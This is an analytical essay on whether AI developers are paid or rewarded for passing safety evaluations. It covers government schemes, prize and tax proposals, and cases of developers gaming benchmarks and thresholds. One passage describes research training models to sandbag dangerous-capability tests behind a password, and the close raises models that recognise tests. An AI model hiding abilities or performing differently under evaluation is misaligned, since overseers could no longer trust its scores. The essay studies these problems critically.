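An injury rate is most informative when the workforce is large and the buyer can check the log. A firm with 2,000 full-time workers and a rate of 2.0 has 40 cases a year, and chance will usually move that number by about six in either direction. A drop to 20 would almost certainly have a cause other than chance. Medical and compensation records can help show whether fewer people were hurt or fewer injuries were recorded. If the log is accurate, the buyer can learn about ordinary injuries from it, but very little about the risk of explosions.

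Leaks and overdue repairs are a better guide to that. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, and if they had happened independently, chance would usually have moved the total by only about 20. The rise of 208 was far too large to be luck, and it was visible before the explosion. Better reporting could explain part of it, so someone would still have had to inspect the pipes. Once a buyer pays for fewer leaks, workers also have a reason to leave small ones unrecorded, as they may already do with injuries.

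## Are AI developers paid for passing safety evaluations?

No scheme in force seems to pay AI developers money for a good score on a safety evaluation, although the American government had carried out dozens of evaluations of AI models by late 2026. The closest thing to a reward is access to a market. For example, China requires some AI services to pass a content test before launch, and American agencies can stop using a model after assessing it. Cash prizes, tax credits and official rankings for safety are still proposals.

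In the table, "market access" means permission to sell or a better chance of selling, and "legal protection" means a stronger defence if somebody sues.

| Who rewards | What is measured | Form of the reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Abilities and risks that matter for national security | None announced | Agreements in force |
| CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA) | Performance, security and functions in federal offices | None announced | In force |
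| White House, under an executive order of June 2026 | Ability to carry out cyber operations | None; a high score brings a request for early access | In force, voluntary |
| GSA, under a new contract clause | Automated assessments, including of safety | Market access: agencies can suspend use | In force since October 2026 |
| Federal agencies buying language models | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Market access and payment | In force, but not a safety evaluation |
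| Insurers | An audit against a private standard | Insurance cover | On sale |
| Microsoft's board | Executives' work on cybersecurity | Direct payment: part of a bonus | Announced in 2024 |
| California, under SB 813 as introduced in 2025 | Certification by a private body | Legal protection | Original bill |
| European Union | Safety milestones | Direct payment: a prize for the first to arrive | Proposed in 2024 |
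| US tax authorities | Spending on safety research, purchases of certified products | Direct payment: lower tax | Proposed in 2025 and 2026 |
| US government, under a "safety charter" | Leadership in safety | Market access: priority in tenders | Proposed in April 2026 |
| US government, through a ranking and a medal | Safety problems solved | Reputation | Proposed in April 2026 |
| US government, as a condition of contracts | A safety review | Market access | Proposed in May 2026 |

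Some of these schemes reward a developer for taking a test, whatever the result. The government may learn a lot from the test, but the reward gives the developer no reason to raise its score, honestly or dishonestly.

### Tests with no pass mark

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far and mentions no pass mark, payment or other reward, though the agreements themselves may contain terms that the announcement omits. A pass mark would be an odd fit because developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can find out what the models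 can do. For example, the government can use a finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network without treating it as a pass or a fail.

A developer may still gain from the feedback, or from telling customers that the government tested its model. It can't gain much from published results at the moment. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center has stopped publishing its research. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

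CAISI also works with GSA, which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. Under a March 2026 memorandum, it helps GSA develop ways to evaluate models for USAi, a platform through which federal employees use AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) doesn't mention any credit in tenders for a good score. GSA says it expects the work to produce guidelines and checklists that agencies can use to assess AI tools for their own purposes. An agency could use these to favour a safer model, but neither announcement requires it to.

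The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A high score therefore brings scrutiny rather than a reward. A developer in a hurry would be slightly better off with a model just below the threshold, though it could also decline to take part. The order rules out a mandatory licence and creates no enforceable right or benefit, so a developer that cooperates can't demand anything in return.

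Secrecy makes the test harder to game, because a developer can't easily prepare a model for questions it has never seen. But secrecy also makes it hard to earn a reputation from the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or say who took part. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". OpenAI could take credit for participating, but outsiders couldn't tell how the model had done.

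Outsiders also can't tell whether the test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

### Selling to the government and releasing on time

GSA's new contract clause comes closer to a reward. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model, including for safety, and suspend its use. A developer that does badly could therefore lose federal sales. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers GSA purchases of language models that receive or produce government data. It mostly concerns how contractors handle that data,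 and it holds contractors responsible even when another company built the model.

The clause works like a threshold, so a developer close to suspension has the most to gain from gaming the assessments. But if agencies vary the assessments and run them without warning, they avoid the mistake made in pollution monitoring, where a published calendar let counties clean the air only on the one day in six when it was measured.

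The federal government already ties payment for language models to truthfulness and political neutrality, which a White House budget office memorandum requires. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that agencies should treat these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, and that the Pentagon issued template contract language for them in October 2026. These requirements are not safety evaluations, but they show that federal buyers could also write a safety requirement into their contracts.

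A recent dispute over federal access to AI models was about restrictions on their use. In February 2026 the developer Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, after a California court had struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation. In October Anthropic nevertheless announced an agreement with the General Services Administration that gives government bodies a 40% discount. Neither the designation nor the discount depended on how its models did in a safety evaluation.

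The government also has informal power over releases. In the weeks after the June order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). De Mooy thinks the developers probably cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more.

The threat of a shutdown could be a much larger incentive than any subsidy. A developer whose model brings in $50 million a day would lose $950 million in sales during a 19-day shutdown. But without published criteria, nobody outside the process can tell whether a good safety evaluation makes a shutdown less likely. If officials respond mainly to how cooperative a developer is, the developer will put its effort into cooperating, much as the Navy's shipbuilder could earn fees for being responsive to officials.

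### Legal protection, insurance and executive bonuses

A government can reward developers for earning a safety certificate, without spending any money, by making them harder to sue. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, a state-approved private body would certify a model, and the developer could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Protection from lawsuits can cause neglect in a way that a cash reward doesn't. Suppose a precaution that the safety certificate doesn't cover costs $3 million and would reduce the developer's expected damages by $5 million. A developer that fears lawsuits will take the precaution. If the certificate defeats any lawsuit, the precaution no longer saves the developer anything, so the developer has a financial reason to drop it. A weaker defence would remove less of the incentive. If the certificate only halved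 the chance of losing in court, the precaution would still save $2.5 million, and the developer would be close to indifferent.

Insurers can reward certification too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI products with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This mostly concerns businesses that build products on top of a model, rather than the developers that train the most advanced models. One advantage over a government certificate is that the insurer loses money when a certified product causes a covered loss, so it has a reason to look for dangers the audit misses and to change the audit when customers learn to game it.

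An insurer that covers losses up to $50 million pays the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to study the worst accidents in particular. Insurers also learn from claims, and catastrophes are too rare to produce many.

Executive bonuses are the clearest case of pay that depends on something like safety. In June 2024, after serious breaches at Microsoft, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. This measure covers the security of the whole company, not its AI models' results in safety evaluations. Because the board judges each executive's work, the bonus resembles an award fee. It is hard to game by improving a single number, but directors may be lenient, as GAO found defence officials were, particularly if they work closely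 with the executives they assess.

### A prize for the first developer to arrive

The most direct proposal to pay for results comes from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue that developers invest too little in safety because they keep most of the gains from more capable models but bear only part of the harm their models do. They want the European Union to announce a series of milestones, such as a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for it, and pay a fixed sum to the first developer to reach each one. All developers could then compete for the next milestone.

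Paying AI developers for passing safety evaluations has been compared to the advance market commitment for a pneumococcal vaccine, which guaranteed a price to any company that produced an effective one. The government pays only for success and doesn't have to choose a method. But while a clinical trial can establish fairly well whether a vaccine works, no test does that for the safety of an AI model.

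Rehse and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that developers could game a safety measure. If the measure counted forbidden words, for example, a developer could satisfy it by avoiding those words while its model still produced harmful content. They propose two defences. The EU would measure safety through red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Different testers would use different approaches, so a developer would find it hard to prepare for them all. The EU would also measure performance to make sure that models stay useful, since the safest model is one that produces nothing. It could do this, for instance, through Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models. Rehse and colleagues consider this difficult to game, a claim that can be checked against the record of AI leaderboards.

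How good does the red teaming have to be? Suppose the prize is €100 million. A developer can spend €40 million on real research, with a 60% chance of winning, or €5 million on training its model to withstand the testers' usual attacks.

| Prize | Average gain from real research | Chance of winning at which gaming pays better |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €20 million | above 25% |
| €200 million | €80 million | above 42.5% |
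| €400 million | €200 million | above 51.25% |

With the smallest prize, the testers have to stop the gamed model at least three times out of four. With a larger prize, they don't have to stop it as often, because the chance of winning matters more relative to the cost. Doubling the credit for a certificate didn't have this effect, because both routes to the certificate were certain to succeed. This supports Rehse and colleagues' advice to set prizes high when in doubt, provided that red teaming makes real research more likely to win than gaming. If gaming had the better chance, no prize would be large enough to favour research.

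Paying only the winner also discourages caution. If the prize is €100 million and an extra month of checks lowers a developer's chance of being first from 60% to 45%, the delay reduces its expected winnings by €15 million. A developer that has fallen behind may give up on the current milestone, but it gets a fresh start at the next, as a salesperson with a daily quota does each day.

The proposal covers neglected goals in less detail. Someone has to decide which kinds of safety to reward, and a prize for factual accuracy gives developers no reason to stop their models from helping people make weapons. The performance measures don't solve this, because they protect the model's usefulness, not the kinds of safety the prize leaves out.

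The EU would also have to decide how large each prize should be, but developers know more than it does about what a breakthrough costs. Rehse and colleagues suggest asking registered developers to name the smallest prize that would make them compete, and how much they would pay for the specialised chips used to train models. The organisers would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar prize. A start-up that needs €20 million but asks for €60 million would probably be offered chips at the price named by a large company that values them more highly. If it had to buy 100 chips at €40,000 each that were worth only €25,000 each to it, the exaggeration would cost it €1.5 million.

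The method works less well if developers collude. If five similar start-ups all ask for €60 million, the organisers may match them with one another, and then none overpays for chips. If colluding raises the prize by €40 million and each start-up has a one in five chance of winning, each gains €8 million on average. Rehse and colleagues recognise this problem but think careful design could reduce it, and they would rather have imprecise information than none.

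### Tax credits and relabelled research

Other proposals would pay developers for safety research, whatever the results. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate that leading developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making their models powerful as on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and give the money to public research. They favor a tax credit because it makes safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

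To qualify, a developer would only need to persuade the tax authority that its research is about safety, not pass an evaluation. The obvious danger is that developers would relabel other research as safety research, as the lift firm logged breakdowns as planned maintenance.

An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also included escalating penalties for developers that didn't comply. According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, qualifying spending would include staff training, testing models against attacks and research into how models reach their decisions. He also reports that the draft acknowledged that real safety work is hard to tell from superficial work, and that companies might exploit loopholes or move abroad. It proposed starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them later, because waiting for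 perfect measures would favour research on capabilities.

It's much easier for an official to verify that a developer paid ten people to test a model than to establish that the tests made the model safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) explains why it's hard to tell which work improves safety. Research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often counts as safety research by default, and scores on some safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. Ren and colleagues want people who create new safety evaluations to report how closely the scores correlate with general ability. A tax authority could use this information to exclude work that would have happened anyway, but it would have to judge each project's results as well as its budget.

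Taking back the credits after a failure adds only a small deterrent. If a developer has received $25 million and has a 1% chance of a serious failure, its expected loss is $250,000. The penalties in the 2025 draft could have been larger. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also list measurement problems and leakage among the pitfalls of such taxes, and conclude that each tax has to match the harm it is meant to reduce.

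The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar credit. The rate would be 25% for security research, if the developer spends more than it did the year before, publishes its findings and maintains a public policy on how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The spending rule is a sensible attempt to avoid paying for research that developers already do, but any increase in spending also raises the threshold for the next year's credit. Suppose the credit covers only the increase, and a developer that spent $50 million last year plans to spend $600 million over the next four years.

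| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| Credit | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Uneven spending | 50 | 250 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| Credit | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The developer earns four times as much by bunching its spending into alternate years, but a research team that shrinks every other year would probably achieve less. A fixed baseline would remove the incentive to bunch spending.

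A subsidy can also do harm even if nobody games it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one only somewhat more concerned often makes things worse. The subsidy lowers the price of computing power, which a developer can use for either purpose. A tax credit for safety research alone should be less dangerous, but only if the tax authority can tell which research is about safety.

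### Would gaming a modest subsidy be irrational?

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), an essay that argues for rewarding safety while Washington is reluctant to regulate, Arbel responds to the worry that developers would relabel capabilities work as safety work. He accepts that the two are hard to distinguish, and says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed audits for this reason. But he calls it "economically irrational" for developers to build elaborate schemes to redirect modest subsidies towards capabilities. He argues that they already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so they would risk their reputations for a little extra money that would change nothing.

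This is a good argument that one kind of abuse won't happen. If a developer already funds every capability project it considers worthwhile, a tax credit won't lead it to start another. A start-up that is short of money might use the credit to start one, but if it is making a loss, it may get nothing from an ordinary credit until it owes tax.

However, a developer can relabel capabilities research as safety research without redirecting anything. Suppose it spends $1 billion on capabilities and describes $100 million of that as safety research. At ARI's rate of 25%, it receives $25 million for work it was going to do anyway. This is worthwhile even if it doesn't need the money for capabilities, because shareholders are happy to have $25 million for any purpose. The public loses the money, but the developer does no more capability research than before.

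Whether relabelling research pays depends on the risk of being caught. If the paperwork costs $2 million, the chance of discovery is 10% and a developer that is caught must repay the credit, the scandal would have to cost another $205 million to make relabelling unprofitable. A large developer could plausibly lose that much if important customers left, so Arbel may be right about outright fraud. His argument is weaker for research that could fairly be described either way, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. An auditor is less likely to object to that description, and few customers would regard such an objection as a scandal.

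One of Arbel's own examples also suggests that a broken promise can be slow to hurt a developer's reputation, since the developer can win praise for the promise well before outsiders learn whether it kept it. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel it later left the team with only 1 to 2%. He uses the example to show that a rich company may still underfund safety, and that a credit could change how it spends its next dollar.

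His precedent for the tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of approved drugs followed. The comparison supports his view that a credit can redirect research at rich companies, but these drugs had to pass a regulator's review before companies could sell them. AI safety research has no such review, so the credit itself would have to do more to separate good research from bad.

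### Priority in tenders, rankings and medals

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter", under which developers that showed leadership in safety would receive priority in federal tenders, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. The reward resembles procurement credit, so its value depends on how often safety would decide a close tender. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to the largest developers. The dispute also shows that the government can exclude a developer for restricting military use, so a charter would be worth less to any developer that expected such a dispute.

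Customers would also get a reward, such as a tax credit worth 10% of what a business paid to use a certified model. Arbel suggests starting with simple requirements and revising them once or twice a year, which would make it harder for developers to prepare for a known test. But under each version, a developer that only prepared for the test would still get the same reward as one that made its model safer.

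Arbel also wants a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public ranking of the developers that solve recognised safety problems first. He concedes that companies can game tax credits, but argues that they can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a public ranking or impress their peers. He adds that researchers already compete for status, that a good reputation could help developers recruit, and that the effects of status tend to last after a programme ends.

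He assumes that reaching the top of the ranking requires the achievement. Whether it does depends on the measure, not on whether the winner receives cash. In Baker's model, a developer that values each place in the ranking at $10 million behaves exactly as if somebody paid it $10 million per place. Switching from money to prestige changes the size of the incentive but not which actions raise the score. American nursing homes received no bonus for their published scores either, and they still neglected the unpublished aspects of care.

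Peer recognition is a better defence against gaming than a ranking, because experts can examine work closely and needn't announce a formula in advance. But Ren and colleagues' point about famous researchers applies here too. Experts may admire work because of who did it, and a developer can hire well-known people more quickly than it can solve a hard problem. Arbel would require medal winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools, which should help because other researchers could test whether they work.

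His evidence for prestige is weaker than it looks. He cites a study commissioned by NIST, which runs the Baldrige award for business quality, that estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Companies that compete for the award may already be improving, so the benefits are hard to attribute to it. He also cites injury rates about 50% below the industry average in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, but those programmes admit workplaces partly because their injury rates are low.

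In May 2026 ARI called for making a safety review a condition of federal contracts. A developer couldn't make up for a bad review with a lower price, as it could under a points system. But if the condition only required a review to take place, a developer could meet it with any result. If developers had to pass, one slightly below the pass mark would have a strong incentive to improve its model, but an equally strong one to find out the reviewers' questions in advance.

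## Have AI developers gamed evaluations or neglected what they leave out?

To show that an AI developer has gamed an evaluation, a critic needs evidence that the developer's reward depends on the score, that the score has improved, and that progress toward the goal hasn't improved with it. Showing neglect requires the same evidence, except that the goal is one the evaluation leaves out. When an evaluation tests for dangerous abilities, the developer usually prefers a low score, because a high one can lead to costly safeguards or a delay.

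| Case | Does a reward depend on the score? | Did the score improve? | Did the goal fail to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's content test | Yes, permission to launch | Yes, in one reported case | Unclear, with some signs of neglect |
| Private testing on Chatbot Arena | Only through reputation | Probably | Partly |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Only through reputation | Yes | Yes, for the version people could download |
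| Safety benchmarks that track general ability | Rarely | Yes | Unclear |
| Weak testing for dangerous abilities | Yes, a low score avoids costs | Not established | Not established |
| Developers' revised thresholds | Yes, a revision avoids costs | No, the threshold moved instead | Unclear |

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of payment in any of these cases. Isolating it would require comparing developers that earn something for a score with similar developers that don't.

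### China's content test

China offers the clearest reward for passing. A chatbot or other generative AI service that could influence public opinion has to complete a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, and AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* gives 988 by 30 June 2026. Neither count includes services that failed or gave up, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from them. Even Apple needs a partner whose model has passed. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that Apple had to work with a Chinese company to offer its AI features there and chose Alibaba.

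The pass marks come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The tester draws questions at random from banks that must change at least monthly.

| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
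|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row closes off one easy way to game the test, because a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

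Luck can decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. A model that answers 7% of the questions it should refuse does not meet the standard, but on a sample of 300 it would still pass about one time in ten. If its developer could repeat the test five times with fresh samples, the model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Developers can also train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model, then retesting it. This training bank has a different name from the banks used for the pass marks, but the rules for building the banks don't require developers to keep the questions separate. The standard's 2024 forerunner, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces, had providers assess their own services and submit the report with their filing. If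 a developer writes the questions, trains on them and marks the answers, a high score can be very weak evidence of safety.

In addition to these reports, registering a model involves several cycles of direct testing by the authorities, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee in Hangzhou who told the Financial Times that a special team from the regulator came to the company's office and did the audit in its conference room.

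Even a developer that never sees the officials' questions can learn something from each failed attempt. Euronews (2024), also drawing on the Financial Times, describes a company whose model failed the first round for reasons the company didn't understand. The model passed later, after the company guessed at the problem and made adjustments. This is the only reported case of a score that rose, and the company is anonymous. Its adjustments may have fixed a real fault, or only what the officials happened to ask about.

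A small industry apparently also helps developers prepare for evaluations. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that work much like test-preparation services for students. This shows that developers care about passing, but coaching can teach the subject or only the exam, and the summary doesn't establish which the agencies do.

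Whether the developers gamed the test depends on whether the government is getting what it wants, however objectionable that may be. It does seem to be getting political control. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, reports that three Chinese chatbots given the same questions all followed the official line. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that an updated model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was more evasive on sensitive questions than its predecessor. Control was less complete in 2024, when the best model scored only 66.4% on a set of hard political questions from Fudan University, according to Lider's *china creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024). But those questions were meant to be difficult, so the result isn't comparable with the official pass marks.

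The evidence on other kinds of safety is more mixed. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China find its chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. He also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to "jailbreak" in English. Jailbreaking means using a trick to get round a model's safeguards, such as claiming that bomb-making instructions are for a film scene. The standard requires questions in every language a service supports, so language alone shouldn't explain the weakness. Developers may have concentrated on plainly worded questions and neglected tricks. Or they may have less experience with jailbreaks than their American competitors, who resist them without being paid to.

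Woo adds that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared. This only weakly resembles Volkswagen's software, because the missing censorship was probably in filters that the developers add to their online services, and those filters still work for users in China, whom the government cares about most. However, the standard defines the content it tests as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter shouldn't help a model reach the 90% pass mark. The researchers may have run their tests before the standard took effect, but Woo doesn't give a date.

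### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

When Rehse and colleagues proposed Chatbot Arena for the EU's safety prizes, they considered it difficult to game. The site ranks models by public votes. A visitor types a question, sees two anonymous answers and votes for the better one, so the score measures how much voters like a model's answers, not how safe the model is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released its Llama 4 models.

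Testing many versions and choosing the one that scores best can raise a score in two ways. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points up or down. The best of the 27 will on average score about 20 points above its true level. This gain is temporary, because people keep voting after the release and the luck averages out. But if some versions really do appeal more to Arena voters, the developer has found the one they like best, and its advantage lasts. That version may also be the most useful, or it may only be the most cheerful and give the longest answers.

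To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received 1,052 and 1,069. They also found that developers had very unequal access to the Arena's questions and votes. When they trained a model on this data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't improve. Of all the evidence on rankings, this result is closest to what gaming would produce, although it comes from the researchers' own experiment.

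The Arena's operators rejected much of the paper. They said it contained errors, that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, and that any developer could submit more versions. They added that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, so a gain on it doesn't show a gain on the Arena. That is a fair objection to the paper's estimate of the size of the effect, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selective publication, because a reader who sees one score can't tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

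Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick is a clearer case. In April 2025 the company advertised a score of 1,417 for the model, which put it second on the Arena. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. When the Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, as TechCrunch (2025) reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark*.

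The Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He hadn't run the Llama 4 project, but he had little to gain from criticising his former employer.

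Maverick clearly meets two of the three tests, because its score was high and the people who downloaded the model didn't get what the score measured. The third test, a reward, is harder to establish because nobody paid Meta for its rank. Meta presumably hoped to attract users and researchers, but no study has estimated what second place was worth.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Ren and colleagues studied which safety benchmarks simply track general ability. They gave many models a range of general tests, combined the results into a single score, and checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others, such as some measures of bias, did not. The study dates from 2024, so its list of good and bad benchmarks is out of date, but the method still works.

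A safety score that correlates closely with general ability may still reflect real safety, since a more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods. But suppose a government pays €2 million for each point gained on a truthfulness benchmark, and a developer's next model scores 12 points higher. If 10 of those points come from general ability, the government pays €20 million for progress that the developer was going to make anyway. This resembles the creaming of easy clients in employment services. It isn't neglect, because the developer hasn't given anything up, and it becomes gaming only if the developer picks the benchmark for that reason.

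Later research has added other reasons to distrust a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and concludes that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. One study in the review found that 29 of 60 popular benchmarks no longer separated the best models well. Another found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A developer that skips these checks can report a difference due to chance as progress without lying.

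Developers also differ in how many attempts they allow an attacker. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that allows one attempt per question will report a success rate of 1%, while one that allows 100 will report 63% for an equally safe model. Ulurmak and Kurban found no protocol that all the leading developers apply consistently, and want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance.

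Researchers can check whether a model has been tuned to a known test by writing a new test of the same difficulty and comparing the model's scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school maths problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The leading models did about as well on both sets, but some others did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Their developers may not have intended this, because popular test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data by accident. The result is also limited to maths and may not hold for safety tests.

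### Tests on which developers prefer a low score

Many developers promise stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. This gives them a reason not to test too thoroughly for those abilities. Getting a model to show the most it can do, called elicitation, takes effort. The tester may need to write better instructions, give the model tools, allow many attempts or train it a little more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, found that most such techniques improved results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

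Suppose a developer promises to add $30 million of safeguards if its model completes at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 45% with one attempt and no tools, and 65% with ten attempts and a set of standard tools. The developer can truthfully report the lower figure and save the money. The higher figure is closer to what a determined criminal would get, though neither is the "true" one.

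A developer could also train a model to hide an ability. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user entered a password. They did this to show that it's possible, and no company is known to have done it to a released model.

Ordinary weak elicitation is more plausible. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were eliciting too little from their models and weren't publishing enough for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. If he is right, the reported scores were too low, but not necessarily because of the cost of safeguards. Developers were also working to tight release dates, and elicitation is difficult even for people who want a high score. To tell these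 explanations apart, an investigator would need to know whether the same company tried harder on tests where a high score benefited it.

### Moving the threshold

A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold can also rewrite the threshold, since it usually wrote the commitment itself. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal a model. About a week later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to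 avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

These revisions are not gaming in the sense used here, because they change the consequences attached to the measure but not the measure itself. They were also public, so critics were able to compare the old text with the new and object, whereas a lift firm that falsifies its log hides what the city needs to know.

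But a revision can do harm even when the developer makes it openly. A developer that can move its own threshold has less reason to prepare for it than a contractor that hopes the Army will extend its deadline. The timing of Anthropic's 2025 change is awkward for this reason, though it doesn't prove why the company made it. Anthropic may have found that part of the standard was impractical only when it tried to meet it. A revision is easier to trust if the developer makes it before it knows its next model's scores.

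There is also a serious argument for dropping a pledge to pause. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up with less safe models. This worry motivates the work of Jensen and colleagues on competing developers. But dropping the pledge means it was less dependable than it seemed to anyone who relied on it.

### When the model recognises the test

In the cases so far, the developer had something to gain. Models can also do better on a test than in use without anyone having planned it, and critics often fail to distinguish this from gaming by developers.

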